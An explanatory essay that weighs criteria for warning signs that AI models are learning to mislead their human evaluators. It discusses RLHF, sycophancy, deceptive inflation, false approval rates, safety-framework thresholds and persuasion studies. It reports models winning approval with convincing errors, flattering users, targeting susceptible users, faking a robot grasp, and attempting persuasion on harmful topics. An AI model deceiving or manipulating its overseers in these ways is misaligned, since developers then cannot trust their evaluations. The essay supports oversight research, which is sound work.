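# What should count as a warning sign that AI models are learning to manipulate their evaluators

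## What evaluator manipulation is and what a warning sign has to do

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on human judgement at two points. During training, people compare or score a model's answers, and their judgements become rewards that shape what the model learns. Before a release, people try out the finished model, and their impressions help the company decide whether to release it. An evaluator is a person in either role.

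Evaluator manipulation occurs when a model wins an evaluator's approval by impairing the evaluator's judgement rather than by doing better work, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a model might bury a mistake under confident argument and invented evidence. Developers and researchers track several measures across successive models as possible indicators of manipulation, but they disagree about which readings justify alarm.

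### How ratings become rewards

The main training method built on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good responses. Second, that model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. Third, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much from its starting point. Companies usually repeat the process, collecting more comparisons and updating the reward model.

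Most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they run it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Besides human approval, developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or code that has tests. For tasks with no such check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (written criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant kinds of supervision.

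A reward model learns what people preferred, including where they were mistaken. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but correctness rises with it only as far as the people who supplied the ratings could recognise correct work.

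*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that even a mild bias in those ratings can grow large in training. Under a standard reward model, each answer has a score *r*, and people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose a user states a false belief, and evaluators prefer the reply that agrees over the reply that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing reply must then score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If these are the only two replies, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 1.5^β. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training then agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5.

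This calculation assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and the bias does not always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled many replies per prompt and kept the top-scoring one. Sampling more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement where the reward model favoured correction. The same training pressure can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the raters rewarded. Commercial reward models, which outsiders cannot inspect, may be more or less biased towards agreement than the public ones.

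### When approval and correctness part ways

Evaluators often see too little to judge well. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how people rated flat images of a three-dimensional scene to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which the evaluators could not distinguish from a grasp in the images. The survey also cites work in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

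*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally compares the behaviour that scores best with evaluators who see only part of what a system does against the behaviour that is actually best. If the highest-scoring behaviour is not the best, it must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", evaluators overestimate the work by more than they would under the best behaviour, and reward the system for it. In "overjustification", the system sacrifices real performance to make its good work more visible. Deceptive inflation is close to evaluator manipulation, while overjustification wastes effort on appearances but can leave evaluators better informed.

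A small example shows how to measure the gap. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and evaluators accept 12 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 60 right, but evaluators now accept 20 of the wrong ones. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right (papers call it the false positive rate), has risen from 30% to 50%. If the evaluators also accept every right answer, overall approval rises from 72% to 80%, and a developer who looks only at approval sees progress. A model that had improved to about 71 right answers, with the false approval rate still at 30%, would get the same 80% approval.

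The false approval rate can mislead too. Suppose the original 40 wrong answers consist of 20 crude errors, of which evaluators accept 2, and 20 subtle ones, of which they accept 10. A better model fixes all the crude errors and changes nothing else. Only the subtle errors remain, so the rate rises from 30% to 50%, although the evaluators judge each answer as well as before.

| | Right | Wrong | Wrong but accepted | False approval rate | Overall approval |
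|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 72% |
| After: wrong answers more convincing | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| After: crude errors fixed | 80 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the bottom row, this leaves the 20 subtle errors. Evaluators accepted 10 of them each time, so the apparent rise disappears. The evaluators also need the same time and tools on both occasions, because a rushed evaluator accepts more wrong answers from any model.

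The example does not require the model to want anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing notions of manipulation by four features: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system has intent (roughly, whether it plans how its influence will serve an objective), whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Intent is hard to establish in a language model because researchers cannot directly observe how the model represents the world. A definition based on the evaluator's impaired judgement avoids this difficulty.

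Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training or data to find the strategy. RLHF creates an incentive to mislead evaluators, but researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has already taught models to do it. Wen and colleagues reported that it had. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* accepts that the incentive exists but rejects much of their experiment.

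### Persuading the public, pleasing users, misleading evaluators

Most published measurements cover how well a model persuades members of the public when asked to, or how readily it pleases its users, not how it behaves toward evaluators.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study in which people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers prompted the AI systems to persuade by supplying information, and they attribute much of the systems' success to the amount they supplied. The introduction mentions influence over the people who audit AI systems as a possible danger, but the experiments did not test it. A shift in opinion also does not imply impaired judgement, since good evidence shifts opinions too.

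*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closer. The researchers distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They also measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how much interacting with the model changes what people believe or do. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. However, the researchers had given the model a hidden goal, and the participants were members of the public making choices about policy, money or health. The efficacy measure also counts every change of mind, whether it resulted from honest argument or a trick.

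Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* as the rate at which models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Their participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality. That result links flattery to approval, and so to reward, but it does not show whether flattery misleads evaluators. Someone can notice that a reply is flattering and like it anyway, in which case the developer's problem is people's preferences rather than their judgment.

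Who gives the rating matters. Companies pay annotators to judge outputs, which are often replies to someone else's question. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up, comes from the person the model was answering and may have flattered. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the author of a prompt also rates the replies, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will reward a model for repeating it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback and found that they learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would have shown very little of the manipulation.

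Users can also be evaluators, because their approval can affect both how a model is trained and whether it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward. Favourable reactions from a small group of trial users then helped persuade OpenAI to release it, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The account includes no measure of whether those users had become worse at telling good answers from bad.

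Treating persuasion or sycophancy scores as signs of evaluator manipulation requires three assumptions, all plausible but none established by the scores. The first is that what works on a member of the public with no particular task also works on someone whose job is to look for errors, perhaps with reference material to hand. The second is that a model that persuades when instructed to will also do so without instruction when training rewards it. The third is that the model gains approval by impairing the evaluator's judgement, not by giving useful information or simply being liked.

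### Detecting a failure and warning of one

An indicator might measure the right thing but still come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, November 2026) examines this problem on a much smaller scale, in monitors that track a language model while it writes a single response. The paper studies repetitive loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. A monitor can classify the finished response as failed, detect the loop once it is under way, or warn before it starts, and only a warning leaves time to prevent it.

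They argue that scoring a warning requires a defined onset, so that alarms before it count separately from alarms after it, and a threshold fixed in advance. They place the onset at the first token (a word or fragment of a word) of the first loop. They set each threshold on one batch of responses, at the lowest value that flags no more than a chosen share of healthy ones, such as 5%. They then keep that threshold when testing on new responses.

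Monitors that score almost the same on the usual measure, AUROC, can differ greatly in how early they raise an alarm. AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores separate failed responses from healthy ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the model Apertus, a rule that flags a response when it reaches the length limit scored 0.999. Its alarm came a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scored almost the same, but its first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of loops, with a median lead of 172 tokens. On another model, Mistral, the probe caught 99% of the loops but gave advance warning of only about a quarter of those.

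De Negri and colleagues cite a parallel from hospitals. A widely known model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 across all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had recognised it. The model's predictions seem to have depended partly on clinicians' suspicions.

Loops within one response differ greatly from changes across generations of models, but the two requirements still apply. For evaluator manipulation, the onset might be the first model version whose false approval rate, on a fixed set of tasks with known answers, passes a stated level. The choice of level affects the verdict, since De Negri and colleagues note that a later onset makes every alarm look earlier. A threshold that a developer picks after seeing the scores is even weaker evidence, because some threshold will always fit. Developers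 can instead set an alert threshold beforehand, below the danger level, so that crossing it prompts closer assessment in time. Even a threshold fixed beforehand may work less well on new data. The probe on a third model, Llama, flagged 59% of loops in advance, but only 20% on prompts from new sources.

Lowering the threshold for a warning also leads to more false alarms (warnings when there is no manipulation) and fewer missed alarms (manipulation that triggers no warning). The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

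### The competing criteria

A developer could raise the alarm when an indicator reaches a fixed level, when it jumps from one model to the next, or when its growth speeds up. It could also compare the model with a human baseline, the score people get on the same measure, and act once the model persuades or flatters more than they do. It could wait until several different measures agree, or discount laboratory results until the behaviour appears in real use.

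## The case for raising the alarm at a fixed level

A fixed level is a test result, chosen before anyone tests the model, at which the developer has to act. The main argument for setting one months ahead is that it makes worrying results harder to explain away once the model is ready. By then the company has paid for the training and planned a launch, and people who want to release the model can otherwise find a reason to dismiss almost any result. OpenAI had no such level for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

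A published level also lets outsiders check a company's policy, including what it leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave one policy 0% on whether it justified its exclusions, because the policy omitted risks such as manipulation and loss of control without explanation.

Finally, a fixed level can be chosen based on how much harm it would represent, but a comparison with the previous model only measures change. Suppose a false approval rate starts at 30% and rises three points with each release. No single increase looks alarming, yet after seven releases evaluators accept more than half of all wrong answers. An alarm set at 40% would go off at the fourth release.

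A fixed level has already changed how one company trains its models, though that level was for hacking rather than manipulation. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model, and much of that work remained paused until it met them. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and did not announce that the model met the level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A security incident that summer also pushed the company towards stricter controls.

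### From a danger level to a release decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets out such a procedure and applies it to manipulation.

To set a critical capability level, Google works out the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm in a field such as cyber attacks, and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Without added safeguards, a model at that level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

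Google runs early warning evaluations, built around the same scenarios, to estimate how close a model is to the fixed level. Testers try to give the model suitable supporting software and computing power to see what a system built on it could do. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

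A model could pass the critical level between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below that level, based on test results and expert judgement. The faster models improve, the larger this gap must be. Suppose the critical level is 70 points on some test and models gain up to 8 points between assessments. The alert threshold must be no higher than 62. If progress speeds up to 15 points, a model could score 61 without triggering the alert, and its successor could reach 76 before the next assessment. Google allows for this by testing more often or adjusting the threshold when the gap no longer looks adequate.

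When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the critical level and what risk it poses, and draw up a response plan. Crossing the threshold does not block a release. Most plans focus on security measures to prevent theft of the model and on deployment measures such as further safety training and monitoring.

Google's last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model below every critical level passes. A model that has reached a critical level for misuse can still pass if an internal governance body accepts a safety case, which is an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google regards the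 added risk from its own release as probably low. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective analysis, so the level determines when it must judge whether a model is too risky, but not what it will conclude.

### Google's level for harmful manipulation

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Google had added a level for manipulation to the policy. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes settings as they interact with it. The change must be large enough that one could reasonably expect extra harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially as research develops.

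Google's definition does not specify how large a change in belief must be to count as substantial, how many people it must affect, or which settings count. An outsider with every test result still could not tell whether a model had crossed the level, which removes much of the benefit of publishing it. The April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, but not for manipulation.

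A level defined in words can work. OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level, for example, is reached when a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A working break-in is easy to recognise. But changes in belief come in degrees, and both honest argument and manipulation produce them, so a verbal definition of manipulation leaves much more to dispute.

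### A line at 60%

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) published a number. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be released routinely with monitoring. Crossing a yellow line, an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a red line means suspending development or release until the developer has reduced the risk.

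To test persuasion, the lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy and the use of AI in sentencing. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, exchanged more than five turns with a model, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to move people towards the opposite side while posing as a helpful assistant. They counted a conversation as successful if the rating moved by even one point in the intended direction, and set the yellow line at a success rate above 60%.

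The researchers also repeated the experiment with an AI model, o4-mini, playing the person. The same alarm threshold leads to very different conclusions in the two versions.

| Model doing the persuading | Success with people | Success with an AI "voter" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
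| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

One model in ten crossed the threshold when tested on people, and eight in ten did when tested on the AI voter. GPT-4o was the second least persuasive model with people and the second most persuasive with the AI. The lab warns that AI voters are easier to persuade than people and cannot directly stand in for them. Yet in its summary, the lab places most models in the yellow zone because of their influence on humans, a claim the human results do not support.

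The choice of 60% is also poorly supported. The lab recommended this threshold based on its experimental results, then used it to judge the same results. In the experiments with people, the threshold falls just below the highest score. For biological and chemical dangers, the lab drew partly on human experts' scores, but it offers no comparable basis for the persuasion threshold and no evidence that harm begins near 60%. It gives no number for the red line, which concerns severe or autonomous mass manipulation, because single-session tests cannot assess that.

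Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten newer models persuade AI voters in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update from the same lab. Success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8% for reversing an attitude and from 65.3% to 94.4% for winning a vote for or against a proposal. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest rate on the first task and the highest on the second. Every model exceeded 60% on both tasks. That would be a reason to restrict them all if 60% marked real danger, but without a link to harm, an alarm that every model sets off shows only that the test has become easy. The update includes no new trial with people and gives no yellow or red line for persuasion.

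### Persuasion in other companies' policies and the EU code

In the first, trial version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used to rate persuasion from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It had also said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high rating for persuasion could in principle have stopped a release.

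The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and reserves its procedures for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that a danger must now pass: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for a threshold, but it means that a danger nobody yet knows how to measure gets none, however serious. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its written rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

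Persuasion is still not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the same three as before. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it would develop the framework further and described training models not to exploit weaknesses in rewards, graders or oversight. Exploiting those weaknesses is closer to evaluator manipulation than persuading voters is, but OpenAI set no alarm level for it.

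According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level set in advance. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. That version set no threshold for persuasion, which Anthropic considered too poorly understood. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, provides for risk reports and external review of them.

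These changes weaken the argument that fixed levels bind decision makers. A voluntary level binds a company only until the company rewrites its policy, which it can do under the same commercial pressure the level was meant to counter.

Outside rules are harder for a company to rewrite than its own. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and calls for them to set their own measurable risk tiers for it. OpenAI has signed the code, so dropping persuasion from its own framework does not release it from that commitment. The code describes the danger as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. The second group could, at a stretch, include people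 who approve the release of an AI model, although the phrase fits officials and executives more naturally.

### A level for evaluators

Google's manipulation level concerns someone using a model to manipulate other people. A model can mislead its own evaluators without anyone misusing it, and the damage starts during training. Yet for misuse levels, Google requires a judgement on deployment risk only before external release, not before internal use or further development, which is when RLHF takes place. It may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, who are themselves evaluators. The comparison with rival models makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already use a rival's model gains little from Google's. It doesn't apply to misled evaluators, because Google's ratings are no more reliable when a rival's evaluators have been misled too.

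Another part of Google's policy is closer to covering evaluator manipulation. Google tracks whether a model is good enough at reasoning about its situation and evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Deceiving an evaluator is one way to evade oversight. But RLHF can reward convincing mistakes in a model that has no understanding of its situation, so such a model could mislead evaluators without ever reaching this level. Here too, Google must judge the deployment risk before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

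A developer could instead derive a level from the false approval rate. If a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and evaluators accept every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of approved answers that are wrong is 40*f*/(60 + 40*f*). If the developer decides that at most one approved answer in five may be wrong, *f* can be no higher than 37.5%. The developer would treat that as the danger level and set an alert threshold somewhere below it. The one-in-five limit is a judgement about harm that outsiders can dispute openly.

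The developer can also work out in advance how often chance alone would trigger an alarm. Suppose the true rate is 30% and each judgement is independent. A test with 40 wrong answers will then give a reading above 37.5% about 12% of the time, but with 400 wrong answers that happens less than 0.1% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows that a fixed level can stop matching the harm that justified it. Suppose the next model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Even if evaluators accepted all 20 wrong answers, only one approved answer in five would be wrong, which is the most the developer was willing to tolerate. Yet a reading of 40% would still trigger the old alarm, set at 37.5%. The developer might want a separate limit on how gullible its evaluators become, since evaluators who accept everything provide no check.

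### When a developer may move the line

Google's policy allows this kind of correction. After a model crosses an alert threshold, the response plan may include updating the threshold, provided Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model's capabilities are still far from the critical level. The obvious objection is that Google would be changing the threshold just after a model crossed it, when it has the most to gain from doing so. Google also judges both conditions itself, and because it publishes no numerical threshold for manipulation, outsiders might never notice the change.

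The science is young, and many first guesses at a threshold will be wrong. Keeping a threshold after it has proved wrong will cause more false alarms, and staff who have investigated several for nothing may stop taking the next one seriously. This is a good argument for allowing revisions, but it does not justify every revision made after a model crosses the threshold. A revision is justified if, for example, the false approval rate rose only because the new model had stopped making crude errors, since the measure would be misleading for any model with that pattern. A team's general confidence in the model it is about to release is a much weaker reason.

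A developer can revise a threshold without excusing the model that crossed it. It can investigate that model under the old threshold, publish both thresholds with the reason for the change, and apply the new one only from the next model onward. The delay does little harm at an alert threshold, because a false alarm there leads only to closer assessment. At the danger level, a false alarm can hold up a release, so the developer has more reason to correct a mistaken threshold quickly, but is also more tempted to decide that the threshold was mistaken.

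## The case for raising the alarm at a change or an acceleration

A developer can set a fixed level well only if it knows roughly where harm begins, and for most indicators nobody knows that. The Shanghai lab published a 60% line for persuasion but could not connect it to any harm. A developer needs to know less to set an alarm that responds to change, because it has already seen how the previous model behaved in use and only has to check whether the new one is worse.

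A jump between models also makes its cause easier to find. Successive versions often share most of their training, so if the false approval rate climbs from 30% to 45%, one of the few differences between them is probably responsible. The developer can retrain without each of those differences in turn, and keep the older version in use meanwhile. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it had an older version to go back to, and in its review it could point to the thumbs-up data it had just added to the reward.

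The argument for watching acceleration is that developers test at intervals, and an indicator that grows fast enough can pass any level, known or unknown, between tests.

### How fast models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. Google already sets its alert thresholds further below the danger level when models improve faster.

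Time horizons don't measure manipulation, but they track the length of tasks models can complete, and longer tasks are harder for people to check. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks of about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. An evaluator with one hour could have redone much of the work then, but can check only a sample of it now. The false approval rate may therefore rise just because the answers are longer, even if the model isn't impairing anyone's judgement. To tell these two causes apart, a developer has to keep some tasks the same length from one model to the next.

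The pace METR measured also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A developer cannot assume that manipulation grows as fast as software skill, so it needs to measure the trend in manipulation itself.

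### How large a change has to be

Suppose a developer tests each model on 400 wrong answers, and evaluators accept about 40% of them. Through chance alone, each model's measured acceptance rate has a standard error *s* of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The change between two models includes the errors in both rates, so its variance is 2*s*².

Acceleration is the latest change minus the one before it. With three readings *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, that is (*x*₃ − *x*₂) − (*x*₂ − *x*₁), or *x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁. The middle reading counts twice, which multiplies its variance by four, so if the readings are independent and each has variance *s*², the acceleration has variance 6*s*². If the middle model scores three points too low by chance, the first change is three points too small, the second is three points too large, and the acceleration is six points too large.

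| What the developer is testing | Variance | Standard error | Smallest result significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against a fixed level | *s*² | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| A change between two models | 2*s*² | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |
| An acceleration across three models | 6*s*² | 6.0 points | 11.8 points |

An alarm for acceleration adds little when a developer has only three models to compare. If the indicator did not fall between the first two, an acceleration of 12 points requires a rise of at least 12 points between the second and third, and the alarm for a simple change goes off at about 7. The acceleration alarm can go off alone only after a fall, for instance when the indicator drops six points and then regains them. A middle reading that is too low by chance produces the same pattern.

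Larger tests help, but they take more work. For a 5-point acceleration to reach significance, the developer needs about 2,200 wrong answers per model. A test of that size would detect a true 5-point acceleration only half the time, and raising the odds to 80% takes about 4,500 wrong answers per model. A model that errs on 40% of questions has to answer 5,500 questions to supply 2,200 wrong answers, and one that errs on 20% has to answer 11,000. People then have to judge every wrong answer from three successive models.

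A developer can detect smaller changes by using the same questions and evaluators each time, because some of the error then cancels out. If the readings have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest significant change falls from 6.8 points to 4.8, and the smallest significant acceleration from 11.8 to 8.3. A developer can also wait for more models. If the rate rose steadily by three points per release, comparing two successive models would reveal a significant change only about one time in seven. Fitting a straight line to the results from four models would reveal the rise nearly four times in five, but by then the rate would have risen nine points.

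### When a trend only seems to speed up

Whether a trend is accelerating can also depend on the units. Suppose a false approval rate goes from 80% to 90% to 95%. The rise has slowed from ten points to five, but the share of errors that evaluators catch has halved each time, from 20% to 10% to 5%. It also matters whether the rise is measured per release or per month. If the rate rises six points with one release, over six months, and four points with the next, over two months, the rise per release has shrunk but the rise per month has doubled.

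METR's time horizons have the same weakness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if the difficulty of the tasks models can do rises steadily, progress will seem to speed up as their time horizons pass through the easier range.

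Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from the choice of tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, seems to continue the pattern. But when METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period stayed at 196.

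Measurements also become less precise as a test becomes too easy for the models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because so few of the tasks were still hard enough for the model. An acceleration calculated from such measurements would be very uncertain.

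Even evaluators with good access remain uncertain about the size of an acceleration. METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

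### Persuasiveness from one model to the next

Research on persuasion supports watching for changes more than it supports watching for acceleration. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people short political messages written by 24 models. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Anyone tracking that measure might have concluded that persuasiveness had nearly stopped growing.

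*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, found a different pattern for conversations. In its experiments, 76,977 UK adults took part, and 19 models were instructed to change people's minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a further 1.6 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). If that relationship holds and computing power grows tenfold at regular intervals, models will become steadily more persuasive without any acceleration.

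The larger jumps came from post-training, the later stages of training that include RLHF. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that this exceeds the 3.2-point gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Comparing the two versions directly revealed a jump that a forecast based on size would have missed.

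That is a good reason to test every new version, including the ones a company regards as minor updates, but it is weaker evidence for an industry-wide trend. Among models with their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the same experiments and describes persuasiveness as rising with scale for these models too, but the interval is too wide to establish that.

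A rise in persuasiveness may also come from better arguments. But the 2025 study gives some reason for concern, because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This does not mean that the false claims were what persuaded people. The Institute suggests that models asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. A developer who sees persuasiveness jump could check the accuracy of the model's claims in the same conversations before deciding how worried to be.

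### A jump in willingness to persuade

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, found one change far too large to be chance. Their paper *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will try to persuade someone when asked to, whether or not they succeed. The test has 600 topics, 100 of them plainly harmful, such as mass murder or torture. One model plays the persuader, a second plays a person who disagrees, and a third decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The third model agreed with the majority view of three human labellers 84% of the time overall and 77% on the harmful topics.

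*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for newer models from three companies.

| Company | Earlier model: attempts on harmful topics | Later model: attempts on harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: almost every request |

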